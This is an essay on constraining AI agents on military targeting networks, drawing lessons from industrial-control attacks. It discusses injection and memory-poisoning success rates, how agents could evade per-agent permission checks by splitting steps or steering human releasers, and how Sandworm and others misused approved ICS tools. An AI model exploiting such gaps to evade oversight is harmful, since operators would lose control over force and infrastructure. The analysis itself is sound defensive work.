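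Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against chains on six agents. With a safety reminder in the instructions, chains still succeeded between 57.9 and 82.4 per cent of the time. With Llama Guard, a separate model that screens requests, they succeeded between 46.7 and 66.5 per cent of the time. Llama Guard did better than the reminder against chains on all six agents, but the reminder did better against persuasion on all six. This gives modest support to placing the check outside the agent. However, Llama Guard flags suspicious requests without tracking the state of the system, so this test did not measure a true sequence rule either.

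### One sequence shared among several agents

A rule about what one agent may do in sequence fails when two agents divide the work. If one agent labels the aircraft hostile and another messages the battery, each has obeyed the separation-of-duty rule, but the crew still fires. One agent can do the same across two sessions if the permission check keeps no record of earlier sessions. Starting a new session for each task helps protect against planted text that would influence the agent in a later task, but it makes this failure more likely unless the check keeps its own history.

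An agent's memory can also carry an attack from one session to a later one. In *AgentLAB*, text planted during one phase influenced what the agent did in a later phase. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted all the task injections but carried out the attacker's goal in 38.8 per cent of the planted-memory cases.

The best answer is to attach the history to the object rather than to the agent or session. The system would record on the aircraft's track that an AI agent had changed its label, and the check would refuse any AI agent's message to the battery about that track. All the AI agents would count as one party. This is reasonable when they run on the same model, read the same reports or can send each other instructions, since they may all make the same mistake. It also means that no AI agent could send a legitimate warning about that track, so the warning would have to come from a person or an independent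 system.

A history of this kind needs a reliable shared log. The source field on a Lattice override would not be enough, because it keeps only the most recent source. Anduril also describes override distribution as "eventually consistent", meaning that separate nodes may temporarily hold different information. Two agents working through different nodes could each pass a check before either node had received the other's change. A single log that put every call in order would prevent this as long as the nodes could reach it.

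If a node lost contact with the log, the unit would have to either refuse calls whose history was missing or allow them on old information. Oktenli would have the system stop when authorisation is absent. That is clearly right for a strike, but blocking a warning to a crew under attack may be more dangerous than sending it on old information, so the rule may need a different default for each kind of message.

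Even a perfect log would record only the calls that pass through it, so the unit could not search the full sequence if an ally's agent on another network sent the message or an officer read the false label over the radio. But every route in the battery example ends with the same crew, so a second rule could apply there. Before anyone fired, the battery's software could require the label and the identification reply to come from independent sources, whoever had sent the warning. This would work only if each record listed its source and agents could not alter that entry.

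## The case for agents that draft and people who release

In the battery example, the crew fires only after somebody has tasked a sensor, labelled the aircraft hostile and sent a message. An agent that can do none of these things cannot cause the engagement, whatever order the steps come in. People who favour draft and release would therefore let an agent read, analyse and draft, but give it no tool that commands a sensor, a network or a weapon. A person reads each draft and decides whether to release it.

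On a network like Lattice, the agent could fill in every argument of a "create task" call and save the draft in a queue. If the releaser approves it, separate software makes the call with the releaser's credentials. This is stricter than a permission check that only sometimes requires a person's approval, because there the agent still holds the tool and a badly written rule could let its call through. A drafting agent has no credentials for "create task", so planted text that takes over the agent can spoil a draft but cannot move a drone without the releaser's approval.

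The agent still has some authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense, because it can cause any effect that the releaser is willing to approve. Draft and release alone also doesn't solve the composition problem. Three officers could each release one of the steps in the battery example, and the crew would still fire. To prevent this, one person would have to see all the drafts about an aircraft together, including those that colleagues had already released.

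### What the Pentagon has disclosed about Agent Network

The Pentagon's description of Agent Network, which it announced in June 2026, resembles draft and release. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The programme builds on work by Palantir, whose software underpins the Pentagon's Maven Smart System for targeting, and Lumbra, which supplies software for coordinating agents.

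This statement rules out selecting targets and striking them, but leaves open whether an agent may task a sensor, send a message or change a track. The announcement does not list the agents' tools or describe any permission check. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the network would also speed up work that now requires manual coordination across systems and teams. An agent could do that by drafting requests for people to send, which would be draft and release, or by sending them itself. MeriTalk's report also puts people in "supervisory roles", which could describe either arrangement.

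Assurances about Agent Network would not cover agents that units build for themselves. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the programme describes enthusiasm for letting people across the department build their own agents, but acknowledges that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

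### What the rules require

According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety, and the developers remain accountable for the result. The same principle applies to a drafted order, although an officer cannot test a strike beforehand as a programmer can usually test code.

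The main American rule on weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, summarises its standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must design weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgement. This standard does not specify whether a person must approve each attack or how much time they should have to consider it.

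The directive may not cover many of the agents that worry supporters of draft and release. Cody Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) that the directive expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. Nichols wants the Pentagon to bring such agents into its command structure anyway. An agent that only relabels tracks might fall outside the directive, even if a crew fires because of the label.

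In June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The new version is meant to make the armed forces adopt AI with care and choose systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed only an update, although people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

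The memorandum does not require that agents only draft and people release. Its definition of controllability requires only that people can monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An agent that commanded drones directly could meet that definition if somebody watched it and could intervene afterwards. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. A commander could therefore decide whether to require a person to release what an agent drafts. The memorandum also orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which might cover agents that the weapons directive leaves out.

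The Pentagon is preparing a new command to use autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials had set deadlines for the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

### People approve almost everything

Having agents draft and people release depends on those people sometimes refusing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission requests from a programming agent that by default asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August.

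A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

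A second releaser would help less than one might expect. *The Cove*'s article suggests requiring a second authority for AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold. If two people each missed 86.4 per cent of dangerous drafts and their errors were independent, both would miss about 75 per cent (0.864²). Their errors would probably be correlated, because both would read the same draft and the second might assume that the first had checked it.

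Anthropic ran this study to justify replacing prompts with its automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Officers releasing strikes would have much more reason to pay attention. But they would be tired by the end of a watch, and a well-made false draft would be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

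The approval rate may also be a poor measure of users' trust in the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. If a releaser could press such a button for a whole class of drafts, the agent could release those drafts without further approval.

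Some agent software runs destructive tools without requiring a person's approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined pairings of such tools with the applications that run agents. The tool's developer and the application's developer can each leave confirmation to the other. No software enforced an approval in 60.7 per cent of the pairings across 25 applications, and in 74.9 per cent across all 41. This is a good reason to keep the credentials away from the agent instead of relying on an approval prompt to appear.

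### Drafts and displays that steer the releaser

A careful releaser can also make a bad decision because the agent chose what to show. A commander who receives three options from Agent Network selects the target, as the Pentagon promises, but does not see the options the software left out.

The article on *The Cove* describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. A legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The officer has not met the people who spent sixteen hours building the intelligence picture, and cannot fully audit the model. There is no time to repeat the analysis, so the officer has to judge whether the recommendation seems trustworthy.

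The article cites Peter Layton's argument that AI encourages automation bias (excessive trust in a machine's output) and a bias towards acting. His example is Lavender, a system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. According to press reports based on accounts from unnamed intelligence officers, personnel approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military calls the reported figures baseless and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The public evidence does not settle how long reviews took, so the case only weakly supports any particular claim about human error.

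Track displays could mislead a releaser more than a draft does. Suppose an agent labels an aircraft hostile on the shared map at 09:00 and drafts a warning about it at 09:20. The releaser checks the warning against the map, sees the hostile label and approves, having only compared the agent's judgement with itself. The draft-and-release requirement therefore has to cover "update track" as well as commands, and the agent's proposed labels should appear in a separate layer until a person accepts them.

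Better displays might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in products show only a raw command on a single line, and some ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. For a "create task" call, the releaser should see a map with the drone's route, the sensors that would switch on and when a person last identified the target. Software outside the agent should draw that display from the actual call, because an agent that wrote its own summary could describe a strike as a search.

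The article on *The Cove* also proposes questions for the legal adviser to ask aloud. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI. It is probably the most useful, because answering it requires the releaser to consult a source the agent did not choose, though this takes time.

### When there is no time to approve

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 20 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds. If the crew's equipment needs 15 seconds to confirm the track, and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance, 27 seconds remain for a decision. A missile at 600 metres per second would arrive in about 33 seconds, and even an instant approval would come too late. (These are illustrative figures.)

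This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but a weak one for giving a language-model agent control of the weapon. Even without any checks, the agent in Li and colleagues' timing test needed about six seconds for an office task. Some missile defences already have automatic modes that avoid that delay by applying preset criteria. A person has time to read and approve the criteria, the area and the period in advance. An agent could help draft the criteria, but should have no way to switch the mode on or edit the records it uses.

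Most work at a headquarters is slower than missile defence, so its staff could still have a person release drone tasks and messages even if a ship's crew could not do the same for its guns. Delay can still do harm there. In his September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapons, and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo covers approvals for fielding equipment and leaves the rules on using it unchanged. Requiring a signed explanation for rejecting a drafted order would make refusing more work than approving, and people who already approve almost everything would refuse even less.

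Nichols objects to the releaser for a different reason. Military units are supposed to keep acting on their commander's intent when they lose contact, and an agent that can only draft is useless if it cannot reach a releaser. He would instead treat agents as subordinates under a commander who is responsible for everything they do. His evidence comes from dozens of agents in his basement that buy underpriced computer hardware, which he admits does not translate to combat. He would start with intelligence and cyber operations and "hold the line before kinetic force", so his disagreement with draft and release is mainly about sensors, networks and messages.

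### Approving consequences instead of calls

One response to the evidence on fatigue is to ask people about fewer things. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a single command but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. People seem to pay more attention when they can see what a series of steps is for. Some of the rejected plans were probably refused as a matter of taste, since a programmer may turn down a safe plan in favour of a neater one, so the 39 per cent figure does not measure how often people catch dangerous plans.

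Under approval by consequence, an action's effect determines whether a person must approve it. A unit might let an agent search its files and prepare camera tasks freely, but require a person's approval before a radar transmits, a drone approaches a border or a weapon fires. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped U.S. forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February, an average of at least 120 a day. Ten minutes of review for each would take about 21 hours a day, which three officers on eight-hour shifts could cover. Real targeting reviews involve more people and the strikes would come in bursts, but the total is manageable.

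Routine drafts could easily overwhelm the same officers. If agents also produced 2,000 camera tasks, labels and messages a day, one minute on each would take more than 33 hours. The officers would either stop reading the drafts or spend less time on the strikes.

It is difficult to decide which effects need a person's approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared approval policies in simulations where each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the software asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31 per cent of sessions, mostly through effects that the policy allowed without asking. This model of fatigue is an assumption, and changing its settings changed the ranking of the policies. A more solid result is that payments an attacker split into small pieces always succeeded when the software had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when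 it had one. A drone that moved towards a border in small steps would pose the same problem.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a running total for military agents. Each tool call a has a score ι(a) between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent has to stop for re-authorisation when

ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ) ≥ B,

where B is a budget that the commander sets. In Sahoo's worked example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 and share a group budget of 25, so they cannot all spend their full allowance. This would catch an agent that did harm through many small actions.

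A budget alone is a poor control on weapons. Since no call scores more than 1, a drone with a budget of 5 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to stop. Sahoo also wants agents to show their planned calls and projected use of the budget in advance, which would help if someone read the plan. A simpler safeguard is to require a person to release every call above a certain score, whatever remains in the budget. The scores would have to change with the weapons control order in force. Sahoo illustrates the proposed framework with an invented scenario and has no field results.

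People can also release a limited class of actions with a single approval. *Options, Not Clicks* tested this with ConLeash, a system that lets a user limit "Always Allow" to certain resources, such as one email domain. Participants chose these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones in the ordinary design, and the system allowed 41.9 per cent of calls without a new prompt because they fell inside an existing limit. In the same way, an officer could approve camera searches by drone 3 in area A until 10:00. This is a compromise between the two approaches, because the agent would hold a tool with argument limits. It seems reasonable for a camera search, where the worst the agent could do within those limits is waste a morning.

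### When nobody answers

A unit must also decide what happens to a draft that nobody approves. Under draft and release, the default is not to act on it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes software that works this way for sensitive tools. It scans the code an agent has written, pauses if it finds a listed tool, and resumes only after explicit approval. However, an administrator can configure it to approve automatically, and on a weapons network that one setting would remove human approval.

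A countdown that sends an order unless somebody objects would remove the person from the decision almost as effectively. An officer might appear to be supervising, but the strike would go ahead if they left the room, lost the connection or fell behind. Oktenli's rule that a system should abort if authorisation does not arrive would prevent this.

A ship may sink if its interceptor has to wait for an absent officer, so its commander has to decide before an attack whether to use the automatic mode. As a middle course, Sahoo suggests letting agents that miss a scheduled check-in continue with reversible actions only. A surveillance drone, for example, could keep filming and stay on its route but could not switch on its radar or leave its area. Similarly, an agent waiting for a person to release its draft could keep updating it.

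An old draft has the same weakness as a permission granted hours in advance, because the situation may have changed by the time the releaser approves it. Each draft should expire after a fixed time, and the software should refuse to send it if the target's position or identity has changed since the releaser saw it. The approval should cover only the exact arguments on the screen, so that the agent cannot change the coordinates while the releaser is reading the old ones.

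## What application whitelisting did and did not stop on industrial control networks

Almost all tests of agent permissions so far took place in simulated offices and banks, and the people who built a defence often tested it themselves. Industrial control networks, which run power stations, waterworks and factories, have a longer record with real attackers. For more than a decade, American officials have recommended application whitelisting, which lets a computer run only the programs on an approved list, just as an allow-list limits an agent to approved tools. Plants are probably the best place for such a list, so its failures there should worry anyone who plans to rely on one elsewhere.

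### Why plants suit a fixed list

A computer in a control room may run the same few programs for years. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) recommends application whitelisting because plants are "relatively static". Some plants run almost continuously, with only short maintenance windows. Others depend on old machines whose operating systems are no longer supported, so there may be no patch to install.

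Antivirus software suits such machines badly because it looks for programs that resemble known malicious ones, so it needs constant updates and can miss anything new. *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems*, which the U.S. Department of Homeland Security wrote with the National Security Agency, points out that even unskilled attackers can produce a new variant that no antivirus list contains. A whitelist blocks the variant because nobody approved it. This policy, called deny by default, has almost no drawback on a machine that never needs new programs.

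### How the software recognises a program

When a program tries to start, whitelisting software on the machine compares it with the approved list. DHS describes four ways to make the comparison:

| What the software checks | How an unwanted program could pass |
|---|---|
| File name | An intruder gives the program an approved name |
| Path, meaning the folder it is in | An intruder copies the program into an approved folder |
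| Signature of the company that made it | The company signed it, but the plant does not need it |
| Hash, a code computed from the file's contents | Somebody approved that exact file by mistake |

DHS advises against whitelisting programs by file name alone and recommends whitelisting by file path only on office networks. A hash is the strictest test because changing a single character of a file changes its hash, but somebody has to approve the new version after every update. Trusting a company's signature avoids that step, but it allows everything the company signs.

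An agent's allow-list usually identifies tools by name, which is the weakest of these tests. This matters less if the unit's own software decides which code each name runs, because the model can't give its own code an approved name. It matters a great deal if outside suppliers provide the tools, which is why the Five Eyes agencies want lists to include versions.

Plants usually build the list by running the whitelisting software in learning mode, which records what runs on a machine, preferably starting from a copy known to be clean. An engineer reviews the result, and the software then switches to blocking mode and blocks any program not on the list. DHS warns that some programs run only in an emergency, so the software may never record them in learning mode. An engineer who doesn't know about those programs could leave them off the list, and the software would then block them when the plant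 needs them.

For critical processes, DHS suggests that plants may prefer alert mode, in which the software asks the user whether to run an unlisted program. This is sensible because wrongly blocking a program could disrupt the process, but it gives up much of the protection, since an intruder who has taken over an operator's session can approve the program.

### What the official estimate covers

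The U.S. government's best-known figure for the value of whitelisting comes from a December 2015 DHS paper that listed seven strategies for protecting control systems, with whitelisting first. Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a specialist blog, cites a chart in the paper for the estimate by ICS-CERT, the department's emergency team for control systems, that whitelisting would have mitigated 38 per cent of the incidents reported in 2014 and 2015. According to Control Global's *DHS suggests security strategies* (2016), operators reported 295 incidents to ICS-CERT in the 2015 fiscal year, and many more went unreported or undetected. If the 38 per cent share applied to those 295, whitelisting would have mitigated about 112 of them and left 183 unmitigated.

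This is a large benefit for one measure, but the figure is the agency's judgement about past incidents, not a comparison of plants with and without whitelisting. "Mitigated" can also mean that the damage would have been smaller. The estimate covers only reported incidents. Intruders who use a plant's own software are harder to notice than those who install a virus, so whitelisting may have been less useful against all intrusions than against the reported ones. But plants have little reason to publicise a virus that their whitelist blocked, which biases the estimate the other way.

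Whitelisting most clearly stops unapproved programs that arrive on a machine. NIST built and tested an example defence that includes it and published the results in a guide for manufacturers (NIST, 2022). In one scenario, as SecurityWeek describes it, malicious software reaches a factory workstation on a USB stick, and whitelisting can prevent the infection. NIST's general guide treats whitelisting as one layer among several and advises plants to consult their suppliers and test the rules before using them. NIST began revising that guide in January 2026 (*Pre-Draft Call for Comments*, 2026), so the advice may change.

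DHS acknowledged that whitelisting does not stop someone from misusing an approved program, has trouble with scripts that run inside approved software, and often misses an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials.

### Blackouts through approved programs

In December 2015, intruders caused a blackout in Ukraine by taking over operators' control screens and opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. They sent the commands through software the operators used every day, which a whitelist would have had to include.

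*Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid also involved steps such as disabling backup power and wiping control systems. A whitelist might have blocked a wiping program, which would have made recovery easier. It is unclear whether the 2015 victims had whitelisting on the affected computers, so its effect there is hypothetical.

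Proska and colleagues at Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated a later blackout in October 2022 that coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian cities. The attackers were from Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. They had reached a server that ran the control software for a set of substations, and may have had access for up to three months. They loaded a disc image containing scripts, which probably started a utility that came with the control software. The utility reads commands from a text file and gives them to the control system, which passes them on to the substations. Mandiant never recovered the text file but believes it contained commands to open breakers.

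That utility would have been one line on a whitelist, but it could carry any command the control system understood. Lattice's "create task" has the same property.

Mandiant does not report whether the server had whitelisting, so its effect here is also hypothetical. A list that approved the whole software package would have let the utility run. A stricter one might have blocked the scripts, although the attackers could perhaps have started the utility by hand. Leaving the utility off the list would have had the best chance of stopping them, and Mandiant recommends blocking such utilities where feasible. The manufacturer had switched off the underlying interface by default in 2014, but the victim was running an unsupported version that left it open.

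That is a good argument for a short list here if the operators didn't need the utility. A short list would not have helped against intruders who controlled an operator's screen, as in 2015, because operators can also run such commands by clicking a button.

Using a program already present gave Sandworm cover. Mandiant thinks it also saved the group time, and that Sandworm may have prepared the part of the attack aimed at the substations in as little as two months. If other groups adopt this method, whitelisting will be able to limit a smaller share of attacks than it could in 2015.

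### FrostyGoop and the hydropower plant

FrostyGoop is malware that sends commands in Modbus, one of the most common languages for industrial equipment. In early 2024, attackers used it against a municipal energy company in Ukraine, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for about two days in freezing weather. *FrostyGoop’s Zoom-In*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the commands went to heating controllers and caused inaccurate measurements and malfunctions.

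FrostyGoop was a new program, so a whitelist would have blocked it on any plant computer that had one. But the attackers may not have run it on a plant computer. If a controller is reachable over the internet, attackers can send it commands from their own machine, which the plant's whitelist does not cover. Unit 42 counted about 1.09 million Modbus devices exposed to the internet in one month of 2024. It could not confirm how the attackers got in, and it is unclear whether the targeted company used whitelisting.

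In 2025, pro-Russian hackers twice interfered with a small hydropower plant near Gdańsk, Poland. Militarnyi's *Russian Hackers Attack Hydroelectric Power Plant in Poland*, which relies on the Polish news site CyberDefence24, reports that they set operating values to the minimum or maximum, and the generator and its rotor stopped. The hackers' own video showed them working through the plant's control interface, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Hackers Breach Polish Hydropower Plant in Major Cyberattack*. If the plant's computers had an application whitelist, it would not have stopped the hackers, because they did not need to run a new program.

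### Poland, 29 December 2025

The most thoroughly documented recent attacks took place in Poland on one winter day. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. Whitelisting should have stopped one part of these attacks.

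At some of the farms' substations, the attackers ran a new data-wiping program on the computers that display the equipment's status. A whitelist in blocking mode would ordinarily block an unapproved program, so either these computers had no such whitelist or it failed.

However, the attackers had logged in as an administrator, using a default password that nobody had changed. They first altered the machines' settings on 8 December, three weeks before the attack. DHS warns that administrators can modify or bypass most whitelisting products, so the attackers had the rights and the time to approve their own program. Whitelisting would have been reliable only if that account couldn't edit the list. The equivalent for an agent is to run it under an account that cannot change the permission check or its records.

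The same wiper reached the large heat and power plant, where security software detected and blocked it by looking for malicious activity, without needing a list of approved programs.

The attackers also damaged the substation controllers. They logged in to some with a default account and installed corrupted firmware, the software built into a device. Newer versions of these controllers could check the firmware's signature, which is whitelisting by signer, but no operator had turned the check on. The check might not have stopped them anyway, because attackers could bypass it through a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. On other devices the attackers used built-in accounts to delete essential files, which required no new software. The farms kept generating electricity but lost contact with the grid operators.

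More than seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another attack that morning, on a smaller plant supplying heat to 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators restored the plant quickly, and nobody lost heating.

A whitelist on the Windows computers at a Polish heat plant would not have stopped the attackers who shut down controllers there, because they did not need those computers. They entered a wind farm's substation and crossed into a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to reach its equipment. From there they took over a controller at the heat plant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* reports that this controller had only a default password. The attackers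 used it to find three other controllers, switched them to stop mode and set a password so that staff could not switch them back.

*OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, published by Netresec, which sells monitoring software, comments that intruders with such access can simply issue "normal" commands. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and staff first assumed they had made a mistake, according to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026). CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. On a busy watch, an agent's misuse of a permitted tool would be at least as easy to mistake for a colleague's error.

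### Filtering commands and senders

To stop a harmful command from an approved program, a plant needs a check on the command itself. A filter between the sender and the controller can check each message before it passes.

Modbus requests are fairly easy to filter because each one carries a number for the function it performs. Unit 42 found three functions in FrostyGoop: number 3 reads values, 6 writes one value and 16 writes several. The values are in registers, numbered slots in the controller's memory that each hold a whole number from 0 to 65,535. A filter can let a monitoring computer read, let only the operators' screens write, and refuse every other function.

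This protocol filtering would have stopped FrostyGoop if its commands came from a machine with no permission to write. It would probably also have saved the turbine at the smaller Polish plant if the filter had sat between the hijacked controller and the others and let only an engineer's workstation stop them. CERT Polska found that the grid operator's mobile network did not even restrict which devices could reach each other, and that this was common in Poland.

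Such a filter would have missed both Ukrainian blackouts and the attack on the hydropower plant, because the commands came from the usual senders. Plain Modbus also does not verify who sent a message, so a filter has to rely on where the message came from on the network, and an intruder who takes over an approved machine gets its permissions.

A filter can also look for unusual patterns. *Living Off the Land in ICS/OT Cybersecurity*, by the industrial security company Dragos, recommends investigating when an operator's screen that normally reads from a controller starts writing to it, or when an engineer's workstation begins doing an operator's job. It also recommends watching for steps in the wrong order. In an attack on a Ukrainian substation, malicious software sent only the commands it needed and left out other steps the protocol expects. Dragos points to custom rules that can spot the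 omission.

An attacker who learned of those rules could send the missing steps too. Dragos also cautions that a departure from the usual pattern is only a reason to investigate. NIST advises plants to consider how automatic blocking might affect the process before they install it. Filters that recognise unusual behaviour may therefore only raise alarms and leave any blocking to a person.

### Limiting registers and values

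A narrower rule specifies which registers a sender may write to and what values it may put there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one register holds the temperature of the water a plant supplies, in tenths of a degree, so that 650 means 65 degrees. If the filter accepts only values from 400 to 900, it allows 501 of the 65,536 possible values, less than 1%. It could also block any change of more than 5 degrees within ten minutes. An intruder would then need five changes over at least forty minutes to lower the water from 65 to 40 degrees, and an operator might notice in that time.

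Range limits would have stopped the hydropower attack, in which hackers pushed settings to their extremes, if the permitted range had been narrower than the one the control interface accepted. They might also have helped against FrostyGoop, but it is unclear which values the attackers wrote. If the commands changed registers that set how the controller interprets its sensors, a ban on writing to those registers outside maintenance would have been more useful than any range limit.

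A breaker has only two positions, and both are within range, so no limit on values would have prevented the Ukrainian blackouts without also preventing operators from opening breakers. Even for temperatures, a range can be too wide. Water at 40 degrees may do no harm in July but leave flats cold in January, and a range that has to work all year will allow it in both months.

### Judging the state of the plant

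Critical-state analysis takes those conditions into account. Engineers list the plant's critical states, meaning combinations of readings in which equipment breaks or people get hurt. The filter keeps a running picture of the plant from the messages that pass through it. For each command c, it works out the state the plant would be in next and refuses the command, or raises an alarm, if

next(s, c) ∈ F,

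where s is the present state and F is the set of critical states, as in the earlier search for forbidden states in the battery example.

A boiler's engineers might decide that it overheats when the burner runs above 20 per cent of its power while the pump moves less than 10 litres of water a second. A filter that checked only ranges would accept any burner setting from 0 to 100 per cent and any flow from 0 to 50 litres a second, because each is legitimate at some time. A filter that checked the engineers' rule would refuse an order to cut the flow to 5 litres a second if the burner were at 60 per cent. It would accept the same order if the burner were at 10 per cent, because the cut is then an ordinary part of shutting down.

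This check covers only the next step, but it can prevent a long sequence of harmless-looking commands from ending badly, because a plant that starts outside F and never takes a step into F stays outside it. This holds only if every change passes through the filter. Pumps also fail without orders, and water keeps heating after a command has taken effect, so engineers would add a margin, such as an alarm whenever the burner is above 20 and the flow falls below 15.

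A filter of this kind could have limited the Ukrainian blackouts, because the harm came from the number of breakers opened. A rule allowing no more than three unplanned openings an hour would have stopped the attackers after three. But grid operators sometimes deliberately disconnect many customers to save the rest of the network. The rule would need an exception for that, and an intruder at an operator's screen might be able to use it.

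Commands to stop a turbine are harder to filter. A stopped turbine is normally safe, so a filter written to prevent physical damage would probably have let through the attack on the smaller Polish plant. To block it, engineers would also have had to list the loss of heating as a critical state. They would have good reason to hesitate, because a filter that blocked a stop command in a real emergency could kill somebody.

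FrostyGoop's commands left the controllers with inaccurate measurements, so a filter that relied on those measurements would have misjudged the state of the plant it was protecting. The filter needs at least some readings from instruments that the attacker cannot alter, much as an air defence crew needs an identification that did not pass through the agent.

Each entry in the table is a judgement about how a filter, if well configured, would have handled an attack, since it is unclear whether any of the victims had such a filter.

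| Attack | List of programs | Command and sender | Registers and values | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015, operators' screens | No | No | No | Yes, if too many open breakers counted as critical |
| Ukraine 2022, built-in utility | Only if the utility was off the list | No | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Only if it ran on a plant computer | Yes, if the sender had no permission to write | Perhaps | Perhaps, but false readings could mislead it |
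| Polish hydropower plant, 2025 | No | No | Probably | Probably |
| Wiper at Polish substations, 2025 | Yes, unless the attackers edited the list | No | No | No |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | No | Probably | No | Only if a shutdown counted as critical |

The wiper is the only attack that a whitelist would have stopped without special conditions on where the malicious program ran or what the list left out, though the attackers held an account that could probably have changed the list. The finer filters would have missed only the wiper, because it destroys data on the machine it runs on and sends no commands to a controller. Plants that add filters therefore still need the whitelist.

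### What carries over to agents

These filters closely resemble the permissions proposed for agents. Limits on functions, registers and values restrict the arguments of a call, and a list of critical states restricts where a series of calls may lead. The cases support the view that checking names alone leaves the most important choices to whoever controls the approved program.

The case for finely limiting an agent's tools is stronger than the 38 per cent might suggest, because that estimate concerns outsiders trying to run their own software. An agent on a command network is already an approved program with valid credentials, much like the intruders once they had reached the Ukrainian operators' screens. A whitelist would not stop it from relabelling the wrong aircraft, because doing so runs no new program. Whitelisting would still be useful on the computer where the agent runs, particularly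 if the agent can write and execute code, although DHS's warning about scripts would apply there too.

In two other respects, the comparison with industrial plants makes agents look easier to control than they are. NIST describes plant traffic as typically more "repeatable, predictable, and designed" than office traffic, so operators can get a fair idea of normal traffic from a month of observation. An agent's calls change with the situation, so a unit could learn little from a quiet month about the first night of an attack. DHS already worries about programs that a plant runs only in emergencies. A headquarters needs its agent most in conditions that a learning period is unlikely to include, which also makes the agent's permissions harder to keep up to date.

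The other difference is that some boiler states are always wrong. No engineer wants a boiler at 60 per cent power with almost no water, so the filter can refuse every command that leads there. In the battery example, the crew is watching an aircraft labelled hostile, which is what the commander wants if the label is right and dangerous if it is wrong. Software that has data only on the state of the network cannot determine whether the label is right. It can detect that an agent is about to produce this state, but then somebody has to look at the aircraft.

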